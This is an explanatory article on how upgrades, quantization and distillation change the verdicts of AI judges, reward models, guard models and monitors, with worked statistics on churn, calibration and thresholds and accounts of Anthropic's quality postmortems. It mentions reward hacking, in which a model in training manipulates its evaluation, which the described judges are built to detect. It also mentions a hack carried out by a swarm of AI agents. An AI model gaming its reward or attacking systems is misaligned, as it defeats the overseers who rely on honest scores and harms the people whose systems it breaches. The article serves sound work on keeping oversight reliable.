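# How upgrades and modifications to AI judges and monitors change their judgment, and how to test for it

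## What automated judges and monitors do, and how they get changed

An overseer is any model whose output people use to judge, score, filter or flag the behaviour of another model. Human raters once did most of this work and still do a good deal of it. But language models now produce far more text than people can read, so developers pass much of the reading to other models. These overseers grade answers during training, block harmful requests, and watch AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) while they work.

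The people who run overseers also keep changing them, usually to make them cheaper, faster or able to read more. A changed overseer can return different verdicts on the same material even when its benchmark score stays the same. Its churn is the share of verdicts that differ between the old and new versions, regardless of which version was right. Anyone who changes an overseer therefore needs to know how the change affected its verdicts, preferably before relying on them.

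AI judges and monitors are now common. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a language model as a common choice of monitor for AI agents, alongside older kinds of security and network monitoring. AI companies, outside organisations and governments all use such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of training runs and internal deployment alongside the company's fixed tests. The best figures for businesses that build on these models come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners with agents in use. Of the 31 who described their evaluation methods, 52% used a language model as a judge, 74% used human review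 and 39% combined the two. The sample is small and the survey is a year old, so these percentages are rough.

### Four kinds of overseer

A judge is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to score an answer or to choose the better of two. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the pairwise version as a mapping:

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

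Some judges take a question and two responses and return a verdict, sometimes with a written explanation. Others take a single answer and return a rating from 1 to 5, or a yes or no. Because a judge's instructions are ordinary text, the same model can grade legal memos and Python code, and rewording the prompt changes the judge just as new weights do.

A reward model gives an answer a single number. Developers usually train one on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, with what *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) calls Bradley-Terry-style preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

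P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, a raw score has no fixed meaning, so a 3.1 from one reward model can't be compared with a 3.1 from another.

A guard model is a classifier that labels inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the earliest deployed guards checked single texts against a fixed list of forbidden categories. Meta's Llama Guard 4 also names the categories a text violates, and an operator can change the list without retraining the model. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Guard models often compute a probability that the text is unsafe, and the operator chooses the cutoff that turns this probability into a label.

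A monitor watches a deployed system and raises flags for review. It may read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Some monitors read a whole transcript and return a single suspicion score. Others give more detail. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which the company's model Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. The output states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. A flag can trigger an automated safeguard or bring in a human reviewer (UK AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026).

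These categories overlap a lot. A judge whose scores are used in training serves as a reward model, and many monitors are just judges with a long transcript in the prompt.

### Training other models and gating releases

Overseers have two main uses, and the same change can be harmless in one and serious in the other.

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes answers, an overseer scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective:

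maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model it started from, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

The reward often comes from a judge that uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) defines the reward as the total weight of the true criteria divided by the total of all the positive weights. Criteria that describe faults can have negative weights, so marking them true lowers the reward. Suppose three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, and the judge marks the first and third true. The reward is 0.7. If a modified judge also marks the second true,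 the same answer gets a reward of 1.0, and training treats it as perfect.

Researchers rarely vary the judge, which is a little surprising given how directly its verdicts enter the reward. Studies of rubric rewards have consistently treated the judge as "a fixed implementation detail", as *Judging the Judges* (2026) puts it, and have usually used a single model.

The other use is deciding what gets released, whether a single answer or a whole model. For single answers, a guard model blocks a reply or lets it through, or a reward model picks the best of several candidates (best-of-N sampling) and the user sees only that one. For whole models, a developer scores a new model's answers with a judge and releases the model if the results meet some threshold. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a study of compressed reward models, adds two more uses, filtering training data and standing in for human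 raters, and argues that in all these roles the overseer's output is a decision. People tend to validate overseers as though the output were only a reported score.

The same update can affect training and release decisions differently. If an update makes a judge exactly one point harsher on every answer, the best policy under the objective above stays the same, so training carries on as before. But a release rule that requires an average score of 7 will now reject models that would have passed last month. This update changes the judge's severity, meaning how harshly it scores overall, apart from how it ranks items. A different update might reverse many close calls in both directions while leaving the average unchanged. The release rule would then give the same result as before, but thousands of individual answers in the training run would get different rewards.

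### Confidence, margins and thresholds

Many overseers attach a probability to their verdicts, and calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the overseer is right. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the verdicts into bins by stated confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were correct:

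ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

The sum runs over the bins, where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total number of verdicts, acc_b is the accuracy in the bin, and conf_b is the average confidence there. Suppose a judge gives 90% confidence on each of 100 pairs and gets 75 right. The gap is 15 points, and if there are no other pairs, the ECE is also 15 points. If the judge also gives 60% confidence on each of another 100 pairs and gets 60 right, the ECE falls to 7.5 points, because half the verdicts are now in a bin with no gap.

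ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so an overconfident judge and an underconfident one can have the same ECE. A useless judge can also be perfectly calibrated. If it gives 50% confidence on every pair and gets half of them right, its ECE is zero.

Calibration matters most when a judge's confidence determines whether an expert reviews a case. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* have a judge score its confidence in each response, send the low-confidence cases to experts, and check a random percentage of the high-confidence ones. If a modified judge becomes overconfident, fewer cases reach the experts. This triggers no error, so teams can detect the problem only through the random sample.

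The margin is the difference between the scores an overseer gives to two options. If a reward model scores two answers 2.3 and 2.1, the margin is 0.2, which is a 55% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. A modification that shifts the two scores by only 0.15 each, in opposite directions, can reverse their order, but the same shifts would not change the order if the margin were 3. Each reward model has its own scale, so a margin is small or large only relative to that model's other margins.

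A guard model or monitor that scores one item at a time, rather than comparing two, flags any item whose score reaches a threshold. An item that scores just under the threshold is a close call. Two rates describe how well the threshold works. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe items that the overseer flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and cannot lower either, so a recall figure is of little use without the false positive rate.

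Operators care so much about false positives because even a low rate can fill the review queue with harmless conversations. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are unsafe. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 800 of the unsafe conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 93% of the review queue is harmless. If a change to the monitor raises the false positive rate from 1% to 2%, the queue nearly doubles. It is therefore common to fix the false positive rate first and then measure recall at that rate. Zhang and colleagues fix theirs at 1%.

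*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes the procedure in detail. Its judges look for reward hacking, in which a model in training gets a high score by manipulating the evaluation instead of doing the work. Each judge receives a general description of reward hacking, an explanation of how the evaluation works, a list of manipulative behaviours, a 0–10 scale with descriptions, and the prompt and response to score. The researchers then set the threshold so that the judge flags 5% of harmless responses in a validation set. They repeat this for every judge in every training environment because judges use different parts of the scale, so a score of 6 may be routine from one judge but alarming from another. An operator who replaces the judge but keeps the old threshold therefore changes the false positive rate and the recall unintentionally.

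### Known biases

Judges also lean in predictable directions. Researchers have documented four leanings in particular:

- Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular slot, such as the one that comes first.
- Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality.
- Style bias is a preference for certain formatting, such as headings and bullet points over plain prose, when the content is the same.
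- Self-preference is a tendency to favour text from the judge's own model or from its relatives in the same model family.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one on rubric rewards, with the same title), measures these biases with pairs that a fair judge should call a tie: the same text in both slots, for example, or one answer with and without markdown formatting. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the option it is suspected of favoring, minus the share on which it prefers the other. A judge that picks the formatted version 70% of the time, picks the plain one 20%, and calls a tie on the rest has a style bias of +0.5. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, instead measure position bias by showing each pair in both orders and recording how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half. They also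 warn against testing for bias by running the judge again and checking whether it agrees with itself, because a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself every time.

### Why people modify overseers

Quantization reduces the number of bits used to store each of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This saves memory, which lowers cost. A reward model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller version fits on a cheaper chip or leaves room to process more text at once. These savings add up for an overseer that reads every conversation on a busy service. The quantized version can also seem like the same model in a smaller file, so it is easy to skip retesting it.

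A longer context lets the overseer take in more text at once, which is useful because AI agents can produce very long transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR's small team had AI models do much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on them. An operator with transcripts like these can extend the monitor's context, or can split each transcript and have the monitor read it in sequence or in layers of summaries. Both approaches change the text the monitor has available when it gives a verdict.

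Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, mainly for speed. A guard model that checks each reply before the user sees it adds its running time to every reply. Singh and colleagues describe the common recipe for judges, in which a large teacher model produces explanations and verdicts for answer pairs whose correct verdict is already known. The developer sorts the teacher's outputs into right and wrong, then trains the small judge either on the right ones alone or on right and wrong ones side by side, so that it learns to prefer the right ones. Some developers also drop the written explanation so that the judge outputs only a verdict, which is faster still.

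A judge trained on mathematics and general chat may have seen few medical or legal questions, so a company that wants it to grade answers in those fields will fine-tune it on examples from them. The judge may also need retraining when the questions stay the same, because newer models write answers unlike the ones it learned from. Singh and colleagues treat changes in the questions and changes in the responses as separate problems.

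Owners also replace judges with newer versions, often because they want a more capable judge, particularly when the models being assessed have improved. Sometimes they have no choice, because the judge runs on a provider's servers and the provider retires it. Anthropic's self-assessment is an unusual case. The model that held the conversation also assesses it, so the monitor changes with every new release of Claude. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the assessments improve as the models do.

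*Measuring Agents in Production* reports from interviews that a newer and better model can break a working system, because the system's prompts and evaluations can be tied to the old model's behaviour. One team dealt with this by keeping the old model running beside the new one. Doing the same with an overseer also lets its owner score the same items with both versions and see which verdicts changed. Those items can include an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of items with frozen human labels.

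## How verdicts can change while the benchmark score stays the same

Suppose the owner of a pairwise judge runs the old and new versions on an anchor set of 1,000 answer pairs, and each version agrees with the human label on 880 of them. Both versions score 88%. But the two scores don't reveal whether the versions got the same pairs right. To find out, the owner has to sort the pairs into a two-by-two table, which might look like this:

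| | New judge right | New judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old judge right** | 850 (both right) | 30 (only old right) |
| **Old judge wrong** | 30 (only new right) | 90 (both wrong) |

The old judge's accuracy is "both right" plus "only old right", and the new judge's is "both right" plus "only new right". If you subtract one from the other, the 850 pairs that both got right cancel, leaving a net change of 30 − 30 = 0. Churn is the gross change, so it adds "only old right" and "only new right" to get 60 pairs, or 6%.

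The "both wrong" cell adds nothing to churn here because the judge must pick A or B, so if the old and new judges are both wrong, they gave the same verdict. When judges give ratings from 1 to 5, two wrong verdicts can differ. For example, if the human rating is 4 and the old judge gives 2 while the new one gives 5, the verdict has changed but the item still counts as "both wrong". For judges like this, owners should count churn by comparing the old and new verdicts directly.

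### How much can change at equal accuracy

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, prove a limit on how far two equally accurate models can differ. Call the shared accuracy α and the share of items that both models get right p. Each model is then right alone on a share α − p. What remains is the share both get wrong:

1 − p − 2(α − p) = 1 − 2α + p

None of these shares can be negative. The share α − p is at least zero only if p is at most α, and the share both get wrong is at least zero only if p is at least 2α − 1. So

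max(0, 2α − 1) ≤ p ≤ α

If a pairwise judge has the same accuracy α before and after an upgrade, the share of its verdicts that change is 2(α − p), where p is the share of items both versions judge correctly. At 88% accuracy, p can be anywhere from 76% to 88%, so up to 24% of the verdicts could change without changing the score. At 60% accuracy, up to 80% could change.

The 24% is an unlikely worst case. To reach it, the new judge would have to correct every one of the old judge's mistakes and make exactly as many new ones. Even the 6% in the table requires 25% of the wrong verdicts to change (30 of 120) but only 3.4% of the right ones (30 of 880). There is good reason to expect wrong verdicts to change more often, as explained below.

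Rababah and colleagues also report a real case of identical scores. They tested the language model Vicuna-7B on Winogrande, a set of two-option questions about what a pronoun refers to. The model scored 52% both before and after quantization to 6 bits, but the two versions were both right on only 29.4% of the questions, so 45.2% of the answers switched between right and wrong. A score of 52% is barely better than guessing, though, and two sets of random guesses would differ on about half the questions, so a competent judge should change far fewer of its answers.

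### McNemar's test

Once verdicts have changed, the owner will want to know whether the new judge is worse or the changes are as likely to be improvements as mistakes. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of question in 1947, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to modified language models.

The test uses only the two cells where the versions disagree. Let b be the number of items that only the old judge got right, and c the number that only the new judge got right. If the two judges are equally accurate in general, each disagreement is equally likely to land in either cell, like a fair coin toss. McNemar's statistic is

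(b − c)² / (b + c)

and chance alone pushes it above 3.84 about 5% of the time. In the table above, b and c are both 30 and the statistic is 0. If the same 60 changes had split 45 to 15, the new judge's accuracy would be 85% and the statistic would be 15, which is very hard to put down to luck. Kübler and colleagues use an exact version that looks only for losses. It gives the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would produce at least b heads.

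Comparing the two versions item by item also makes small losses easier to detect. Both versions judged the same 1,000 pairs and mostly agreed on them, so with 6% churn, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about 0.8 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent estimates would overstate it as about 1.5 points.

In one experiment, Kübler and colleagues reduced the precision of the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's attention calculations, and of the memory they use, to 8 bits. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points over roughly 25,000 questions, though it rose slightly on one of the six benchmarks. Someone reading only the averages could easily have called the drop noise, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

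The test does not measure how many verdicts changed, though, so a high p-value is not evidence that they stayed the same. In *The Vulnerability Window*, quantizing one reward model changed 119 of 2,985 verdicts, 60 from correct to incorrect and 59 from incorrect to correct, but the p-value was 1.00.

### Flips in compressed models

People who compress language models have usually justified it by showing that accuracy on standard benchmarks barely changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) instead compared the individual answers of several models with those of their quantized copies, using six quantization methods and seven benchmarks. Accuracy typically changed by 0 to 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the researchers called "flips". Only one method caused hardly any flips, and it kept the weights at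 8 bits and the rest of the calculation at 16. When the researchers deleted a model's last few layers, accuracy also held up while flips rose steadily with each layer removed.

The flip count leaves out answers that changed from one wrong option to another. Including them would raise the flip rates on multiple-choice benchmarks by another 20 to 40%.

Random damage to a model should lower its score, so it is surprising at first that right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips balance. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Most models also start with more right answers than wrong ones.

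Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with what they call the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's favourite option and its second choice. Quantization changes these probabilities slightly, so it swaps the top two options only when the margin is small. Models tend to have smaller margins on the questions they get wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the average margin was 0.76 on right answers and 0.43 on wrong ones. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. This also explains why easier benchmarks had fewer flips. The same method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense.

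The explanation should also apply to judges if their mistakes cluster among the close calls. Gains and losses may balance even more easily for a pairwise judge, because any wrong verdict that changes becomes a right one.

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model is supposed to be a stand-in for the original, so developers should measure its distance from the original as well as its accuracy. They propose two measures. One is the flip rate. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities behind the answers:

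KL = Σ P_old · log(P_old / P_new)

The sum runs over the possible outputs. Suppose a judge used to give answer A an 80% chance of being better and now gives it 60%. The verdict is still A, so there is no flip, but the KL divergence is about 0.09 with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the probabilities are identical. KL divergence can therefore reveal a change in confidence, and so possibly in calibration, before any verdict changes. But calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities, while counting flips requires only the two sets of verdicts. In practice the two measures agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU.

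### Whether flips are a sign of damage

Later work confirms that answers can flip while accuracy stays stable, but researchers disagree about what the flips mean. Dutta and colleagues took them as a warning sign. They had GPT-4 grade models' replies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and the models with many flips wrote noticeably worse replies than the original models.

Kübler and colleagues object that flips also happen when nobody has modified the model. When they ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its answers flipped. Changing the serving software, the number of chips or the type of chip flipped 2.4 to 2.8%, even at temperature zero, the setting where a model always picks its most likely next token. Rounding causes these flips. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different totals, which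 can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Earlier work they cite found that the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, can shift by up to 9% under changes that should make no difference. Judges that reason at length may be similarly unstable.

They also found that flip rates are a poor guide to harm. The Llama version with 8-bit attention, which had lost 0.79 points, flipped 9.0% of its answers. A version with 8-bit weights and activations flipped 8.7% but lost no measurable accuracy. Both versions would have failed a 5% limit on flips and passed a 2-point limit on accuracy loss.

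For judging whether a model got worse, Kübler and colleagues seem right that what matters is which way the answers flipped and how lopsided the split is. But an overseer's owner has another reason to care about churn. If the verdicts are used as rewards in a training run, or to decide which users get blocked, then changing 6% of them has consequences even if the new ones are equally accurate. It makes sense to report churn alongside McNemar's test, and to run the old overseer twice to measure how much churn occurs without any change to it.

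*The Illusion of Equivalency* is stronger as a proof than as evidence about quantization. Its headline flip rate of 31.8% is 100% minus the share of questions that both the original and quantized models got right, so it counts every question both got wrong as a flip. The paper's own accuracies imply a flip rate of 15.4%. Some of its accuracy changes are also suspiciously large. Llama 3.1 8B falls from 81% to 64% on a science benchmark at 8 bits, whereas the closely related Instruct model lost at most 0.11 points overall in Kübler and colleagues' 8-bit weight versions. The original and quantized models may have run under different test conditions.

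### Other ways an average can conceal a change

A benchmark can also contain so many easy items that a serious loss on the hard ones barely changes the total. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of them. Dropping those questions raised the flip rate of a 4-bit copy from 20.6% to 31.1%, and the smaller test still caught 86% of the flips. Suppose 800 of a judge's 1,000 test pairs are easy and 200 are close calls. A 10-point drop in accuracy on the close calls lowers the overall score by only 2 points.

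Guard models have a worse version of this problem, because a single accuracy figure mixes safe and unsafe items. Suppose a test set has 900 harmless texts and 100 unsafe ones. The old guard flags 90 of the unsafe texts and 90 of the harmless ones, so it gets 90 + 810 = 900 right. The new guard flags only 60 of each, so it gets 60 + 840 = 900 right. Accuracy is 90% both times, but unsafe recall has fallen from 90% to 60%. McNemar's test on the whole set won't detect this drop either, because the 30 newly missed unsafe texts and the 30 harmless texts no longer flagged cancel out. The owner needs a separate two-by-two table for each class.

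Researchers often validate a judge that gives ratings by computing the rank correlation between its scores and human scores. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the items, so if a newer version of the judge scores every answer one point lower, the correlation stays the same even though fewer answers reach a fixed pass mark.

An update can also change which items a monitor flags without changing its benchmark score. A common measure of a monitor's quality is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random unsafe item gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. Suppose an update multiplies every suspicion score by 0.8. The items stay in the same order, so the area stays the same. But an item that used to score 0.6 now scores 0.48, and if the operator has left the threshold at 0.5, the monitor no longer flags it.

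Finally, the test inputs may be shorter or simpler than those the overseer handles in use. A guard model that becomes worse at catching unsafe content in long inputs will still pass a test of short prompts.

### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic's own tests did not catch the decline that users were reporting. Claude was answering users in this case, not acting as a judge or monitor, but anyone who used the affected models as judges through Anthropic's API could have run into the same faults.

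According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first fault began on August 5, when the company's routing system started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made it much more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have later messages sent there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

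The other two faults were in how Claude's servers chose each token. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The second sometimes excluded the most likely token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these faults. The evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often reaches a good final answer despite an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also had different symptoms on different hardware, so the user reports seemed to contradict each other.

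Averaging would have made the routing fault hard to spot in any case. If a misrouted request was 10 points less likely to get a good answer, the overall success rate would fall by less than a tenth of a point with 0.8% of requests affected, and by 1.6 points at the peak, with 16% affected. A test on a correctly configured server would show no fall. Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and deciding to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

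Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes similar problems. One was a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff all missed it. Another was an instruction telling Claude to keep its messages short, which Anthropic added after several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

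## Quantization

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a training run in which a reward model produces about 400 million scores, from 100,000 batches of 512 prompts with eight answers per prompt. According to the guide, production systems use reward models quantized to 8 bits for this work. Most research on changed verdicts is on 4-bit versions, which save more memory but round the weights more coarsely.

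### How rounding changes a score

A weight in an unquantized reward model is usually a 16-bit number. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so quantization has to replace each weight with one of a few allowed values. The simplest method has four steps:

1. Split the weights into small groups, for example of 128.
2. Take the largest weight in each group, ignoring its sign, and divide it by 7. This is the group's step size.
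3. Divide every weight in the group by the step size and round the result to a whole number from −7 to 7, which fits in 4 bits.
4. Store the whole numbers and the step size, and multiply them together again when the model runs.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.14, so the step size is 0.02. A weight of 0.053 is 2.65 steps, which rounds to 3 and is restored as 0.06. The error is 0.007, and no weight in the group can be off by more than half a step, or 0.01. But a single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If this group also contained a weight of 0.70, the step size would be 0.10, and the 0.053 would be restored as 0.10.

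To score an answer, a reward model passes the text through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Rounding makes every product slightly wrong. Some of these errors cancel in the sum, the rest carry over into the next layer, and the last layer turns the result into a score. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, approximates the effect on a margin as a sum over all the weights:

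change in margin ≈ Σ (sensitivity of the margin to weight i) × (rounding error in weight i)

The rounding errors stay the same once the model is quantized, but the margin's sensitivity to them depends on the text. The same errors can therefore widen the margin on one pair of answers and narrow it on another. Errors that move both answers' scores equally don't change the margin. Each bit removed roughly doubles the step size, and therefore the typical change in margin.

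*The Vulnerability Window* compares four ways of rounding to 4 bits:

- Round-to-nearest is the method above, with evenly spaced values.
- FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format, with values closer together near zero. It is the default when someone asks the popular bitsandbytes library to load a model in 4 bits.
- NF4 spaces its values to suit weights that follow a bell curve.
- GPTQ runs sample text through the model and rounds so that each layer's output stays close to the original, even if some individual weights end up further off.

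### Churn in reward models and judges

The researchers quantized eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and ran them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They compared each 4-bit model with its own 16-bit original. Between 1.1% and 12.3% of the verdicts changed. The table gives the churn for the six models from the Skywork family:

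| Reward model | 16-bit accuracy | NF4 | FP4 | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 87.5% | 6.8% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.4% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 92.1% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 94.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

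The other two models, from a family called GRM with a different training recipe, had churn of 2.7% to 5.0%.

The reward model in the previous section with 119 changed verdicts, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, was the Llama 1B model under NF4. Its accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%. Such a close balance is unusual. Accuracy fell in all 24 combinations in the table, and 15 of the falls were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Benchmark accuracy therefore often falls measurably under quantization, but it is a poor guide to how many verdicts changed. The Llama 1B model under NF4 lost 0.03 points with 4.0% churn, while the Qwen3 4B model under round-to-nearest lost twenty times as much accuracy with only 2.3% churn.

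Model size affected churn more than the choice of quantizer did in the researchers' own results, although they write that the choice of quantizer matters more than the choice of model. Going from the smallest model to the largest cut churn by a factor of 5.6 to 8.7, depending on the quantizer. Switching quantizers on the same model changed churn by a factor of 2.3 at most. GPTQ was not reliably better than round-to-nearest. On the Llama 1B model, it kept layer outputs about three times closer to the originals but changed more verdicts.

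Churn was highest on pairs designed to be hard, reaching 12–13% on the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks appealing but does not follow the instruction. It was as high as 8.5% on code for the 1B model and stayed in the low single digits on easy chat. An overseer that handles mostly difficult cases will probably have more churn in use than its benchmark average suggests.

Three chat models used as judges changed more of their verdicts than reward models of similar size did. Qwen2.5-7B changed 4.8% of its verdicts under NF4 and 6.4% under round-to-nearest, although its accuracy rose by 0.07 points under round-to-nearest. Mistral-7B changed 7.0% and 8.0%. Qwen2.5-3B, which was already a weak judge with 67.4% accuracy before quantization, changed 17.0% and 37.6%, well above the 1.1–12.3% range that the paper's abstract gives for reward models and judges together. The researchers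 averaged each judge's scores over both orders of the answers to remove position bias, so a judge given each pair in only one order may change more of its verdicts.

### A noise model of changed verdicts

*The Vulnerability Window* treats the change in margin as random noise. Let m be the original margin, positive when answer A is ahead, and let m + ε be the margin after quantization. Assume that ε follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ and doesn't depend on m.

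If A was ahead, the verdict changes only when ε is below −m. Dividing both sides by σ turns this into a question about the standard normal distribution, and the answer is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If B was ahead, the bell curve's symmetry gives the same result with the sign of m reversed. In both cases

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

σ can be estimated by scoring a set of pairs with both versions and taking the standard deviation of the changes in margin. For the Llama 1B model under NF4, σ is 0.87. The verdict then has a 50% chance of changing at an exact tie, about 28% at a margin of 0.5, 13% at a margin of 1, and 1% at a margin of 2. The noise varies unpredictably from pair to pair, but running the quantized model again on the same pair would not produce a new draw of the noise.

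The researchers call margins smaller than 2σ the "vulnerability window", and between 89% and 100% of the reward models' changed verdicts fell inside it. Generators, the models that write text for users, show a similar pattern. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports that when two language models chose tokens by a margin below 0.1, quantization changed 47% of one model's choices and 51% of the other's, about what a coin toss would give.

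The formula overestimated total churn for reward models in all 30 combinations of model and method. For the Llama 1B model under NF4, it predicted that 7.3% of verdicts on held-out pairs would change, but only 3.8% did. Across the held-out results for NF4 and round-to-nearest, its predictions were 1.3 to 2.5 times the actual churn. The researchers have no explanation for this, but the excess is mostly among verdicts that were originally right. The formula therefore gives a cautious estimate of total churn, though not a guaranteed ceiling for any particular pair.

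For judges, the formula can underestimate churn, which is the more dangerous error. It did so in two of the six judge tests, slightly for Qwen2.5-7B under NF4 and badly for Qwen2.5-3B under round-to-nearest, where it predicted 23.6% churn and the observed figure was 37.6%. These judges sometimes changed verdicts that had margins of 3σ to 5σ, although the formula gives a verdict at 3σ only about a 0.1% chance of changing.

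It also can't predict whether the changes will be improvements. Inside the window, wrong verdicts changed more often than right ones. For the smallest model under round-to-nearest, 30.7% of wrong verdicts changed, compared with 16.1% of right ones. But right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by more than four to one in that window, so more verdicts went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and accuracy fell.

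*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues' study of sixteen models, which found that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise. Shrinkage alone can't explain changed verdicts, because multiplying every margin by 0.6 would not change any verdict. *The Vulnerability Window* also found some shrinkage, but adding it to the formula improved predictions in only 17 of the 30 combinations. Quantization probably both shrinks margins and adds noise, in proportions that depend on the model and the method.

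Measuring an overseer's churn works better than modelling it, unless the material changes. When the researchers used 200 RewardBench pairs to predict churn on the remaining pairs, the measured churn was off by 1.0 point on average and the formula by 2.4 points. On a set of mathematics problems, however, the churn measured on RewardBench was off by 3.4 points and the formula by 0.6, because the formula includes the margins, which were wider on those problems. A simple curve fitted to the margins did about as well, so the bell curve isn't essential.

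### Why small models are more fragile

Each reward model has its own scale, so σ should be compared with the spread of that model's margins. For the Qwen3 reward models under NF4, the ratio of σ to that spread falls from 0.34 at 0.6 billion weights to 0.10 at 8 billion, and the share of pairs inside the vulnerability window falls from 24.9% to 7.0%.

Most of this improvement comes from wider margins. The noise σ falls only from 1.31 to 0.92, which implies that the spread of margins more than doubles. The larger model separates good answers from bad ones more decisively, so fewer of its verdicts are close enough for rounding to change.

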